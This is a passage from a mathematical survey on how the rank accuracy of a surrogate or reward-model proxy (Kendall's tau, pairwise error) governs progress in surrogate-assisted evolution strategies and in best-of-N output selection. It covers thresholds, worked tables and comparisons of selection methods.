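be the mean squared difference in weights that results from using g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most √K · S, where S = √(∇Jᵀ F⁻¹ ∇J) and F is the Fisher information matrix of the distribution. On a quadratic objective, S is simply the standard deviation of f among the candidates.

**3. Bound the difference in weights by τ.** The shares p_f(x) and p_g(x) can differ only because of candidates that f and g put on opposite sides of x, and each of these forms a discordant pair with x. Averaged over x, the gap |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| is therefore at most the discordance rate, (1 − τ)/2. The gap never exceeds 1, so its square is no larger than the gap itself, and the same limit holds for the mean square. If L_u is the steepest slope of u, it follows that

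K ≤ L_u² (1 − τ)/2.

**4. Choose the learning rate.** Let γ be the bound on the error divided by the progress under the true ranking:

γ = L_u √((1 − τ)/2) · S / |∇J·E[Δ_f]|.

If γ is less than 1 everywhere, then

E[J(θ + αΔ_g)] − J(θ) ≤ (−αβ(1 − γ) + ½ α²) B,

which is negative for any learning rate below 2β(1 − γ). A lower τ makes γ larger, so the algorithm has to take smaller steps.

For a general objective, the condition γ < 1 may be impossible to meet with any τ below 1. The required τ depends on the smallest value of |∇J·E[Δ_f]|/S over all θ. This value can be zero if even the true ranking makes almost no progress from some distributions. In that case, only a surrogate that orders all candidates correctly is certain to meet the condition.

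### The threshold on a quadratic objective

Akimoto shows that these conditions do hold, with a threshold below 1, for a convex quadratic objective,

f(x) = ½ (x − x*)ᵀA(x − x*),

where x* is the optimum. Many smooth functions look like this near a minimum. The surrogate need not be quadratic. The threshold is

τ > 1 − M_w² / (9 L_u²), where M_w = Σ w_k (1 − 2k/(λ + 1)).

M_w measures how strongly the weights favour the top ranks. It is 0 if all candidates get the same weight and approaches 1 if the best of many candidates gets all the weight. L_u measures how much a small error in rank can change a weight. Neither depends on A or on the number of variables, so the threshold is the same whether the objective function is shaped like a round bowl or a long narrow valley.

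Take ten candidates with a weight of 1/5 on each of the best five. Their average rank is 3, so M_w = 1 − 6/11 = 5/11. The curve u is steepest at the median, where

L_u = 10 · 9 · (1/5) · 70/256 ≈ 4.92.

The threshold is then 1 − 0.2066/218, or about 0.99905. A batch of ten has 45 pairs, so at this τ the surrogate misorders about one pair every 47 generations.

| Weights | M_w | L_u | τ must exceed | Discordant pairs allowed |
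|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal, best 5 of 10 | 0.45 | 4.92 | 0.99905 | 1 in 2,100 |
| CMA-ES default, best 5 of 10 | 0.64 | 16.7 | 0.99983 | 1 in 12,100 |
| all on the best of 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.9969 | 1 in 650 |
| all on the best of 10 | 0.82 | 90 | 0.99999 | 1 in 218,000 |

If the best of N candidates gets all the weight, then M_w = (N − 1)/(N + 1) and L_u = N(N − 1), and the threshold becomes

τ > 1 − 1/(9N²(N + 1)²).

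When the rule selects the best of N candidates, the permitted discordance rate falls roughly as 1/N⁴. For N = 100, at most one pair in 1.8 billion can be discordant. This rule differs from best-of-N sampling because it moves the whole distribution towards the selected candidate, rather than returning that candidate and leaving the distribution unchanged.

The learning rate must also be small, even when the threshold is met. For a problem with d variables, Akimoto obtains β = M_w/(6√d · λ² w₁²), where w₁ is the largest weight. With ten variables and equal weights on the best five of ten, the limits are as follows.

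| τ | Learning rate must be below | Guaranteed progress, compared with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.008 | 46% |
| 0.9995 | 0.003 | 7% |
| 0.99905 | 0 | none |

The last column assumes the best learning rate for each τ. Even with a perfect surrogate, the mean may move only 1.2% of the way to the average of the selected candidates. CMA-ES as people usually run it moves the mean all the way, so the theorem does not cover it.

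Akimoto's later paper, *Analysis of Surrogate-Assisted Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2024), gives a sufficient condition for the surrogate's update to point in a direction in which J falls. The condition is stated in terms of three measures of correlation between f and g. The paper also bounds the overshooting more tightly. In the example above, the new bound raises the largest permitted learning rate at τ = 1 from 0.012 to 0.031. Akimoto calls the result a partial justification for using surrogates.

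### How much of the threshold is caution?

lq-CMA-ES accepts a discordance rate of 7.5%, about 160 times what the theorem allows for equal weights on the best five of ten. s*ACM-ES uses its surrogate at far lower values of τ. Akimoto conjectures that the proved threshold is not the lowest possible, partly because it is hard to bound the progress under the true ranking.

That bound accounts for much of the gap. For the best five of ten, Akimoto's lemma guarantees that |∇J·E[Δ_f]| is at least 0.107 standard deviations of f. When the search's distance from the optimum is large compared with its spread, f is nearly linear over the candidates, and their true values nearly follow a normal distribution. The actual progress term is then 0.739 standard deviations, which is how much better the best five of ten are than average. Using 0.739 instead of 0.107 in the same proof lowers the threshold from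 0.999 to 0.955.

The rest of the gap comes from steps 2 and 3, which allow for the most harmful errors that a given τ permits. On a quadratic objective these steps are avoidable, because the slope term is simply a covariance:

∇J·E[Δ_g] = Cov(u(p_g(x)), f(x)).

A small enough step therefore lowers J whenever the candidates the surrogate selects are, on weighted average, truly better than the population. The minimum τ that ensures this depends on the kind of error.

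Suppose first that g equals f plus independent Gaussian noise. Candidates with better surrogate scores then have better true values on average, however strong the noise is. The covariance is therefore negative, and any τ above 0 is enough if the step is sufficiently small. This may help explain why the pseudo-surrogate of Hanawa and colleagues, whose errors are also random, was useful at accuracies not far above 50%.

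Now suppose someone designs the errors to do as much harm as possible. The population is very large, its true values follow a normal distribution, and the best half gets equal weights. The surrogate rejects the best 12% of candidates, keeps the worst 12% in their place, and makes the right choice for the rest. The selected half is then no better than the population, so progress stops. If the surrogate orders candidates correctly within each half, its τ is 0.58. No surrogate with a higher τ can stop progress in this setting, so 0.58 is the exact threshold for small steps.

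The exact threshold also depends on the shape of the distribution of true values. It is 0.78 when the problem has one variable and the search is already centred on the optimum, where the distribution is strongly skewed, with a few candidates much worse than the rest. In both cases the theorem's threshold approaches 1 as the population grows, because L_u increases with the square root of λ. A threshold of 0.85 would be high enough in these two examples, but they assume very small steps and a τ that is known exactly.

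### The right selection with a low τ

A high τ is not necessary either. Akimoto gives the example of a surrogate that selects the right candidates but reverses the order within both the selected and the rejected group. With equal weights on the best five of ten, its τ is only 5/45, or 0.11, yet the update is the same as under the true ranking. (Akimoto's printed formula for this example gives −0.09, but counting the pairs gives 0.11.) A rule that requires τ ≥ 0.85 would reject this surrogate.

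*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026), which studies rankings changed by noisy evaluations, also distinguishes the share of discordant pairs from the share of candidates that enter or leave the top group. It notes that the top group affects CMA-ES updates most strongly.

Akimoto's alternative is to correlate the weights instead of the ranks. Let ρ be the ordinary Pearson correlation between u(p_f(x)) and u(p_g(x)). Both have the same mean and the same variance V_u, so

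K = 2 V_u (1 − ρ).

This is an equality, whereas step 3 gives only an upper bound for K. Two surrogates with the same ρ have the same K, but two surrogates with the same τ may not. On a quadratic objective, the condition becomes

ρ > 1 − M_w²/(36 V_u).

With equal weights on the best five of ten, V_u is 0.656 and ρ must exceed 0.991. If all the weight goes to the best of N, the condition is ρ > 1 − (2N − 1)/(36(N + 1)²). The allowed gap between ρ and 1 then shrinks roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/N⁴ for τ.

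In practice, users would estimate ρ from the weights that f and g assign to the same batch. In the example with the reversed groups, this estimate is 1, so the surrogate passes any test. But the estimate doesn't always reflect how harmful a mistake is. If a surrogate swaps the fifth and sixth of ten candidates, one wrong candidate enters the top five and the estimate falls to 0.6. It also falls to 0.6 if the surrogate swaps the best and the worst, which does far more damage. τ is 0.96 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Akimoto leaves it to future work to test whether ρ is the better measure in practice.

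### Checking the condition costs evaluations

The theorem assumes that τ is above the threshold for every distribution the search passes through. Akimoto notes that nobody can check this without knowing f, and that users have to estimate τ from some true evaluations. At the proved threshold, this would defeat the purpose of the surrogate. To be 95% sure that fewer than one pair in 2,100 is discordant, a user would have to test about 6,300 independent pairs and find none discordant. That takes 12,600 true evaluations for a single distribution, and the distribution changes with every update. The lq-CMA-ES demonstration run on the Rosenbrock function needed only 1,177 evaluations in total.

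A lower threshold is much easier to check. Thirty-nine independent pairs without an error would be enough to be equally sure that the discordance rate is below 7.5%, which corresponds to τ = 0.85. But those pairs require 78 evaluations, and lq-CMA-ES usually makes about one per generation. It relies on evaluations from earlier generations, so its estimate of τ can suggest that the correlation is high enough but gives no statistical assurance.

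Akimoto also notes that the theorem gives no method for training a surrogate with a high τ and no estimate of how many evaluations the surrogate saves. An algorithm could lower J at every step and still be slower than one without a surrogate, if keeping τ high takes more evaluations than the surrogate replaces.

### Improvement is not convergence

A steadily falling J does not by itself mean that the search finds the optimum. On the quadratic objective,

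J = ½ (m − x*)ᵀA(m − x*) + ½ Tr(AC).

The first part depends on how far the mean is from the optimum, and the second on how widely the candidates are spread. With one variable, A = 1, a mean 3 units from the optimum and a variance of 1, J is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. If the variance shrank to zero with the mean unchanged, J would fall steadily from 5 to 4.5, but the search would be stuck.

*Beyond IGO-Flow* (Kimura and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes this problem using the true ranking instead of a surrogate's. It assumes an infinite population, which removes the randomness, and a fixed learning rate, and it lets the algorithm adapt the whole covariance matrix. It shows that if the algorithm keeps the best half of the candidates, each update lowers J by at least 0.118 · α standard deviations of f. Since J cannot fall below zero, the standard deviations have a finite sum over all updates, so they shrink to zero,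 and the covariance matrix then does too.

Kimura and Akimoto prove that the mean reaches the optimum if the distribution, measured relative to the shape of the objective, is not too elongated in a large enough share of the iterations, but they have not proved that this condition always holds. In their simulations with ten variables, it held when the initial distribution was wide compared with its distance from the optimum. When the distribution started narrow and far away, a large learning rate could make it very elongated before the mean reached the optimum, while a sufficiently small one limited the elongation.

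The first half of this argument carries over to surrogates. When Akimoto's conditions hold and the learning rate is fixed, each update lowers J on average by at least a fixed multiple of Tr(AC), so the spread again shrinks to zero. But no corresponding result shows that the mean converges to the optimum, even if the surrogate meets those conditions at every step.

### Algorithms that check a candidate before accepting it

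Other theoretical work on surrogates concerns the (1+1)-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps a single solution, the parent, and creates one new candidate at a time. Kayhani (2018), in *Design of a Surrogate Assisted (1 + 1)-ES*, simulated such an algorithm on the quadratic sphere, the function that adds up the squares of all variables, with a noisy copy of the objective as the surrogate. One iteration works like this:

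1. Add a random Gaussian step to the parent to get a new candidate.
2. Score the candidate with the surrogate. If it looks no better than the parent, discard it and make future steps smaller.
3. Otherwise compute f for the candidate. If it is truly better, it replaces the parent and future steps become larger. If not, the parent stays and future steps become smaller.

As with the pre-selection strategy that Hanawa and colleagues tested, the true objective never gets worse, whatever the surrogate's τ. A false positive, meaning a candidate that looks better but isn't, wastes one evaluation, while a false negative misses a chance to improve. A surrogate that rejected every candidate would stall the search because the steps would keep shrinking.

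The theoretical question is therefore how much a surrogate speeds up the search. Yang and Arnold (2019), in *A Surrogate Model Assisted (1+1)-ES with Increased Exploitation of the Model*, analysed this on the sphere. They model the surrogate's error as independent Gaussian noise and measure its quality by ϑ, the noise divided by the typical difference in f that a step makes. For a single random step in many dimensions, true and surrogate values are jointly normal, and a standard formula converts ϑ into τ:

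τ = (2/π) arctan(1/ϑ).

The ϑ values that Yang and Arnold consider, 0.25, 1 and 4, correspond to a τ of 0.84, 0.5 and 0.16. The progress per true evaluation falls as ϑ grows. As the surrogate becomes useless, progress approaches 0.202 in their units, the best that the algorithm achieves without a surrogate. If the step size is well chosen, there is no threshold of τ below which the surrogate does harm.

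Yang and Arnold also use the surrogate to help create the candidate. Their algorithm draws up to 40 trial steps, averages the quarter that the surrogate scores best, then applies the same test as before. Selection therefore depends more on the surrogate, but each iteration still requires at most one true evaluation. In experiments with Gaussian process surrogates, every version needed fewer evaluations than the plain (1+1)-ES. On sphere-like functions with 16 variables, the search was 1.8 to 3.4 times faster with one trial step and 2.9 to 4.4 times faster with 40. The advantage of using more trial steps sometimes reversed on steeper variants of the sphere, which the surrogates modelled less accurately. Yang and Arnold point out that the assumption of independent errors becomes less realistic as the number of trial steps grows, because a real surrogate gives similar errors to similar candidates.

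Kramer (2026), in *Linear Evaluation Complexity of Surrogate-Assisted (1 + 1)-EA on OneMax*, reaches a stronger conclusion for a discrete problem. OneMax asks for a string of n bits that are all 1, and the score is the number of 1s. A simple algorithm that flips each bit with probability 1/n needs about e·n·ln n evaluations. Kramer adds a surrogate that compares two strings correctly with probability a, and evaluates truly only once every k iterations. The expected number of true evaluations is then

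(e·n·ln n)/(a·k),

which grows only in proportion to n if a stays constant and k grows like log n. In simulations with 1,600 bits, a = 0.9 and k = 7, the average fell from 28,831 evaluations to 4,971.

This formula treats errors only as lost time. Under it, a surrogate with an accuracy of 10%, or τ = −0.8, would still find the optimum but would take nine times as long as one with an accuracy of 90%. A search that actually followed such a surrogate would move toward worse strings. Kramer's algorithm avoids this because it compares the two strings by their true scores whenever the surrogate would err. The formula does not count these true-score comparisons, which occur in a fixed share of iterations (10% at an accuracy of 90%). Including them would make the total grow like n log n again.

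## When does picking the best of N outputs by a proxy raise the true win rate?

Best-of-N is easier to analyse than an evolutionary search because it selects only once and leaves the reference policy unchanged. With two outputs, selection raises the true win rate whenever Kendall's τ exceeds 1/3, whatever errors the proxy makes. The τ that guarantees an improvement rises with N, reaching about 0.98 for a hundred outputs, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output that the proxy badly overrates. Many proxies with a much lower τ also raise the win rate, but τ alone isn't enough to identify them.

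Except where ties are mentioned, the results below assume that no two outputs are equally good or get the same score. They apply to one prompt at a time.

### A perfect ordering

A proxy with τ = 1 picks the truly best output of every batch, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, as Razin and colleagues point out.

In this case, the win rate is N/(N + 1), which is 0.67 for two outputs, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The selected output is compared with a random output from outside the batch, and each of the N + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best. The selected output loses only if the random one is the best, which has probability 1/(N + 1).

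### Two outputs

For any output, let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that are truly worse, and let v be the share that the proxy scores lower. If the output comes from the reference policy, u and v are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A selection method's win rate is the average u of the outputs it returns.

Best-of-N returns the output with the highest v. The highest of N evenly spread numbers has the density N·v^(N−1), so

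true win rate = E[N · v^(N−1) · u],

where the average runs over outputs of the reference policy. For N = 2, this is 2·E[uv]. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between u and v, which Schreyer and colleagues write as ρ = 12(E[uv] − 1/4). It follows that

true win rate for N = 2: 1/2 + ρ/6.

Picking the better-scored of two outputs helps exactly when Spearman's ρ is positive. Daniels's inequality, |3τ − 2ρ| ≤ 1, implies that ρ is at least (3τ − 1)/2, so the win rate is at least 5/12 + τ/4. This exceeds 1/2 if Kendall's τ is above 1/3, which means a pairwise accuracy above two thirds.

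The threshold of τ = 1/3 cannot be lowered. If a proxy ranks the worst 21% of outputs above all the others and makes no other mistakes, its τ is 1/3, its ρ is 0, and its win rate is exactly 1/2. Schreyer and colleagues show that for any τ between 0 and 1, swapping two blocks in this way gives the lowest possible ρ for that τ. Daniels's inequality implies that selecting with a proxy whose τ is below −1/3 always lowers the win rate. When τ is between −1/3 and 1/3, selection can raise or lower it.

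Even above the threshold, τ does not determine how much the win rate rises. At τ = 0.5 and N = 2, the win rate can be anything from 0.54 to 0.65. It is 0.54 if the proxy ranks the worst 15% of outputs above the rest, and 0.65 if the proxy places every output in the correct quarter of the ranking but reverses the order within each quarter.

### More than two outputs

For larger N, a bound follows from a change-of-measure argument that Sriraman and Block use. Best-of-N can return an output only if that output is among the N draws, so best-of-N is at most N times as likely as the reference policy to return any given output.

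Now let the returned output compete against a random output of the reference policy. If the proxy decided the winner, the win rate would be N/(N + 1), as with a perfect ordering. The true objective gives a different result only if the two outputs form a discordant pair. Two random outputs do so with probability (1 − τ)/2. For the returned output and its opponent, the probability is at most N times as high, so

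true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N(1 − τ)/2.

This is above 1/2 if τ exceeds 1 − (N − 1)/(N(N + 1)).

The bound is more cautious than it needs to be. In every discordant pair, the proxy overrates one output and underrates the other, and the win rate falls only if the returned output is the overrated one. A random output is the overrated member in half of the discordant pairs that it belongs to, on average. Counting only these pairs halves the loss:

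true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N(1 − τ)/4.

| N | Win rate at τ = 1 | First bound: improvement if τ exceeds | Sharper bound: improvement if τ exceeds | τ of a proxy that brings no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.973 |

The last column comes from proxies that rank a small group of the truly worst outputs above everything else. For N = 100, the group needs to contain only 0.7% of outputs. The exact threshold for N = 100 therefore lies between 0.973 and 0.980, so the sharper bound is nearly optimal when N is large. For N = 2, that bound is loose, and Daniels's inequality gives the exact threshold.

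Under the sharper bound, the permitted discordance rate falls roughly as 1/N. This is strict, but far more lenient than Akimoto's threshold for moving a whole distribution towards the best of N candidates, which falls as 1/N⁴.

A developer can also use the bound to choose how many outputs to draw. The first term grows with N but levels off, while the second keeps growing. If the developer knows only that the proxy orders 90% of pairs correctly, the highest guaranteed win rate is 0.60, at N = 3 or 4. With 99% accuracy it is 0.86, at N = 13, and with 99.9% it is 0.96, at N = 44. To double the best N, the discordance rate has to fall to about a quarter of its value.

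Because the bound is linear in τ, it also holds for averages over many prompts. If τ averages 0.9 across prompts, the average win rate is at least what the formula gives for 0.9. The win rate on individual prompts can be much lower. A proxy that orders all outputs correctly on 95% of prompts and exactly backwards on the other 5% has an average τ of 0.9, but on that 5% best-of-N returns the worst output of every batch.

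### One percent of bad outputs

A single group of overrated outputs can make a very accurate proxy harmful. Suppose the proxy ranks the truly worst 1% of outputs above everything else and orders all other pairs correctly. It misorders a pair only if exactly one of the two outputs belongs to this group, which happens in 1.98% of pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 98% and its τ is 0.96.

Let a be the share of overrated outputs, here 0.01. The batch contains none of them with probability (1 − a)^N. In that case the proxy returns the truly best output, whose true rank u is higher than its proxy rank v by a, because the bad outputs have pushed it down. Otherwise the proxy returns a bad output, whose true rank is lower than its proxy rank by 1 − a. The average proxy rank of the returned output is N/(N + 1), so

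true win rate = N/(N + 1) + a(1 − a)^N − (1 − a)(1 − (1 − a)^N)
= N/(N + 1) + a − 1 + (1 − a)^N.

The win rate peaks at 0.82 when N = 9 and is below 1/2 from N = 69 onwards, where a batch has about a 50% chance of containing a bad output. As N grows further, best-of-N almost always returns one of the worst 1% of outputs.

The result depends heavily on which outputs the proxy misranks. The reverse of this proxy ranks the truly best 1% of outputs below all others and is otherwise correct, so it has the same τ and accuracy.

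| N | Worst 1% ranked on top | Best 1% ranked at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two proxies are equally good for N = 2 because only ρ matters there, and they have the same ρ. As N grows, selection depends more on the top of the proxy's ranking. Missing the best 1% does little harm because plenty of other good outputs remain, but ranking the worst 1% at the top does severe harm because selection becomes increasingly likely to choose one of them.

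An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference, because either proxy would make about ten mistakes on 500 random pairs. To find the problem, a developer would have to look at the outputs the proxy scores highest, for example by running best-of-N with a large N and asking people to compare the results with ordinary outputs.

### When a low τ is enough

Reward models often fall below even the threshold for two outputs. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference data and tested them on pairs of outputs from the policy they were meant to improve. Another reward model stood in for the true objective. By its ranking, the five models ordered between 59% and 66% of the pairs correctly, which corresponds to a τ between 0.17 and 0.32. These values are too low to guarantee an improvement for any N.

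But a guarantee has to cover the most harmful errors that a given τ allows, and real errors may be much less harmful. The exact condition follows from the formula for the win rate. Since u averages 1/2 and v^(N−1) averages 1/N,

true win rate = 1/2 + N · Cov(u, v^(N−1)).

Best-of-N therefore improves the true win rate exactly when true rank has a positive covariance with the proxy rank raised to the power N − 1. For N = 100, the proxy rank raised to this power is close to zero except for outputs near the top of the proxy's ranking. It is 0.37 for an output at the 99th percentile and 0.006 for one at the 95th, so the proxy's errors among lower-ranked outputs have little effect on the win rate.

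If outputs with higher proxy scores are truly better on average, all the way up the ranking, a larger N never lowers the true win rate. This holds even if the proxy misorders a large share of pairs.

When scores are normally distributed, picking the best of N outputs by a proxy raises true quality on average if the proxy and true quality are positively correlated. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) does the calculation for a researcher who tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that scores best on some criterion. If the criterion has correlation r with the error of the reported estimate, choosing the best of N analyses biases the estimate by r times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, measured in standard errors. The same calculation gives the gain in true quality from best-of-N selection, with r as the correlation between the proxy and true quality.

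The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. Selecting by even a proxy with r = 0.1 therefore improves true quality by an average of 0.15 standard deviations for N = 10 and 0.25 for N = 100. This proxy has a τ of 0.06 and orders 53% of pairs correctly. The selected output's win rate is 0.54 for N = 10 and 0.57 for N = 100.

The next table compares two proxies that both have τ = 1/3. One has normally distributed scores with r = 0.5. The other ranks the worst 21% of outputs on top.

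| N | Normally distributed scores | Worst 21% ranked on top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

At an accuracy of 67%, drawing 100 outputs may raise the win rate to 0.83 or lower it to 0.20. The normal model tends to overestimate the win rate for large N because it treats the relationship between proxy and true quality as the same at the very top of the ranking, where a reward model had the fewest training examples.

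### Falling short of a better policy

Best-of-N can be safe and still perform worse than another method would. Sriraman and Block measure this shortfall against a comparison policy π*, which can be any policy that produces only outputs the reference policy could also produce. They write ε for the proxy's pairwise error, which equals the discordance rate when there are no ties. For every N, they prove that

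win rate of π* − win rate of best-of-N ≲ N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M(π*), with M = N/log(1/ε).

The symbol ≲ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The term N · ε · log(1/ε) accounts for the loss from relying on the proxy. It grows with N because a larger batch is more likely to contain outputs that the proxy overrates. The other term, E_M(π*), accounts for the loss from drawing too few outputs. It sums, over all outputs, any amount by which an output's probability under π* exceeds M times its probability under the reference policy. For example, if π* picks at random from the truly best 1% of the reference policy's outputs, each of these is 100 times as likely under π* as under the reference policy. E_M(π*) is then 0.9 for M = 10, 0.5 for M = 50 and 0 for M = 100.

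The proof compares the policies in stages:

1. Replace π* with the closest policy that makes no output more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. This costs at most E_M(π*).
2. Let the proxy judge this capped policy instead of the true objective. By the change of measure, this costs at most M · ε.
3. Imitate the capped policy by accepting or rejecting outputs from a batch of N draws. The imitation fails with a probability that shrinks like exp(−N/M).
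4. Replace the imitation with best-of-N on the same batch. This costs nothing, because best-of-N always returns the output that the proxy scores highest.
5. Let the true objective judge the result again. This costs at most N · ε.

Without ties, the E_M term is unnecessary. No policy can have a win rate above 1, so by the sharper bound, best-of-N's win rate is at most 1/(N + 1) + N(1 − τ)/4 below that of any policy. The term matters when many outputs are equally good, as on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are right, a policy that is always right has a win rate of 0.995. Best-of-10 with a perfect proxy finds a right answer in 9.6% of batches and has a win rate of 0.54. It takes at least 230 draws for best-of-N to come within 0.05 of the policy that is always right. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that the number of draws must grow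 in proportion to M, even when the proxy is perfect.

They also prove a lower bound, which covers every method that draws outputs from the reference policy and sees only their proxy scores. For any such method, there is a true objective, a proxy with a pairwise error of at most ε and a comparison policy for which the shortfall is at least a constant times

the smallest value of M · ε + E_M(π*) over all M.

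This matches the upper bound at the best choice of N, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, then, no method using the same information can do much better than best-of-N with a well-tuned N.

The proof of the lower bound uses a small hidden set of good outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs are good, all others are equally bad, and the proxy gives every output the same score. The proxy's pairwise error is about 0.01, because almost all pairs are truly tied. The scores contain no information about which outputs are good, so for any selection method, there is some set of this size from which it returns an output at most 2% of the time. If that set is the good one, the method's win rate is at most 0.505, while a policy that returns good outputs half the time has a win rate of 0.745. This example depends on ties, so the result does not carry over directly to τ.

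The optimal N depends on the proxy's error and on the comparison policy. Developers know neither exactly, so they would have to try several values of N and compare the outputs using human judgements.

Sriraman and Block extend their results to win rates against a different opponent, such as a strong commercial model. If no output is more than L times as likely under the opponent as under the reference policy, the part of the bound due to the proxy's error is multiplied by L. The proxy's errors now matter most on the opponent's outputs, which may be rare in the data used to measure the discordance rate.

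### Sampling from the top of the ranking

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple change that keeps a large N from doing harm. Their method ranks the N outputs by the proxy and returns a random one from the top 1/M, rather than the highest-scoring one. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the top 100.

Under this rule, no output becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however large N is. The damage from discordant pairs therefore depends on M and no longer grows with N. The bound on the shortfall becomes

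win rate of π* − win rate of this method ≲ E_M(π*) + M · ε + 1/N.

A larger N now only reduces the last term. The rule is also the exact solution to the problem of maximising a policy's average proxy score minus a sufficiently high penalty for making any output more than M times as likely.

In the example where 1% of outputs are bad, setting M = 10 makes about one in ten of the candidates for the final random pick bad, and the other nine are truly good. The win rate is 0.86 at both N = 100 and N = 1,000, while ordinary best-of-N has a win rate of only 0.01 at N = 1,000. Even at its best N, ordinary best-of-N reaches only 0.82.

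When the batch is large and there are no ties, the earlier argument about overrated outputs gives an explicit guarantee for this method:

true win rate ≥ 1 − 1/(2M) − M(1 − τ)/4.

The best choice of M is 1/√((1 − τ)/2), which guarantees a win rate of 1 − √((1 − τ)/2). At 90% accuracy, the guarantee is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for best-of-N under the sharper bound. At 99%, it is 0.90, compared with 0.86.

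With M = 2, the method returns a random output from the better-scored half of the batch. The guaranteed win rate is then above 1/2 whenever τ is above 1/2, and this threshold is exact. For example, suppose a proxy divides the outputs into halves correctly except that it swaps the best 15% with the worst 15%, and then orders each half correctly. Its τ is 1/2, and it brings no improvement. Best-of-100, by contrast, needs a τ of at least 0.973 to guarantee an improvement.

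The method deliberately ignores how the proxy ranks the top outputs against each other, so with a perfect proxy and M = 10, its win rate cannot exceed 0.95, while that of ordinary best-of-N approaches 1 as N grows. M also needs tuning, just as N does in ordinary best-of-N. Sriraman and Block therefore expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-N where they can tune N and do not need performance to hold up at large N.

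### Checking a shortlist

If people can check a few outputs before one is returned, the proxy only has to place a good output on the shortlist. Wilson, Henderson and Quigley (2019), in *Emulation of utility functions over a set of permutations*, use a proxy this way to choose the order in which to run reliability tests on new hardware. Computing the true value of every possible order takes too long, so they rank all orders with a fast approximation and compute the true value only for those at the top.

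If the proxy ranks δ pairs among R candidates in the wrong order (discordant pairs), and δ is at most R − 1, the truly best candidate is certain to be among the proxy's top δ + 1. For example, in a batch of ten outputs with two discordant pairs (τ ≈ 0.91), checking the proxy's top three is enough to find the best one.

As batches grow, a shortlist guaranteed to contain the best output soon becomes too long to be useful. A τ of 0.96 on a hundred outputs means 99 discordant pairs, so the shortlist would have to include the whole batch. Wilson and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a shorter list contains the best output, assuming that all orderings with the same number of discordant pairs are equally likely. By this formula, the best of the hundred outputs ranks first about half the time and in the top seven about 99% of the time.

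A shortlist would also help with the proxy with 1% of bad outputs, although that proxy is not typical in this sense. A batch of 100 contains one bad output on average, and only about one batch in 14,000 contains more than six. The proxy ranks the best good output directly below the bad ones, so a person who checked the top seven would almost always find it.

### Squared error and expected reward

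Theory is less favourable to best-of-N if the aim is high expected reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true objective is a numerical reward and measures the proxy's quality by its mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. It compares best-of-N with a policy π* by the difference in expected true reward.

Their results depend on coverage, which describes how well the reference policy covers the outputs that π* favours. It is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over outputs y drawn from π*, where π_ref is the reference policy. If π* returns a random output from the best 1%, the coverage coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage at most C by at least

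¼ · √(C × mean squared error).

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 (a mean squared error of 0.0025), the shortfall is at least 0.125. Drawing more outputs cannot remove this shortfall, because it comes from information the proxy lacks.

Best-of-N reaches this limit only if π*(y)/π_ref(y) is bounded for every output, not just on average, and N is well chosen. If N is too large, performance gets worse. Huang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an openly available reward model and several reference policies. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is 1/2 plus half the gain in accuracy, so it also rose and then fell.

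Their remedy, *InferenceTimePessimism*, weights each output in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to outputs below it. Rejection sampling then picks an output according to these weights. A regularisation parameter determines the threshold and so how strongly the method favours high scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right setting of this parameter, the method achieves the best possible expected reward in their framework, up to constant factors, and does not get worse as N grows. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

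The method can fail badly for win rates because its weights depend on the sizes of the scores. Sriraman and Block prove this with an example similar to the following. Of the reference policy's outputs, 90% are mediocre, 9% are good and 1% are bad, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.1 and 1 respectively. Picking at random from the proxy's top 10% gives a good output nine times out of ten and a win rate of 0.86. The score-based weights favour the bad outputs so strongly that no setting of the regularisation parameter gives a win rate above 1/2.

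A low squared error doesn't imply a low discordance rate, or vice versa. Rescaling a perfect proxy's scores raises its squared error without creating any discordant pairs. Now suppose one output in ten is excellent, the others are nearly equal, and the proxy adds a random error that is small but larger than the differences among the ordinary outputs. Its squared error is tiny, but it misorders about 20% of all pairs. These mistakes barely lower expected reward, since they only confuse outputs of nearly equal value. A low discordance rate doesn't limit the loss in expected reward, because ranks don't show how bad the worst outputs are.

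The practical advantage of *InferenceTimePessimism*, the more complicated method, is also uncertain. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better, either producing better outputs or needing fewer draws. The clearest benefit of *InferenceTimePessimism* is robustness when nobody has tuned N.

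## Does a correct ordering also raise expected value, and is it enough for reinforcement learning?

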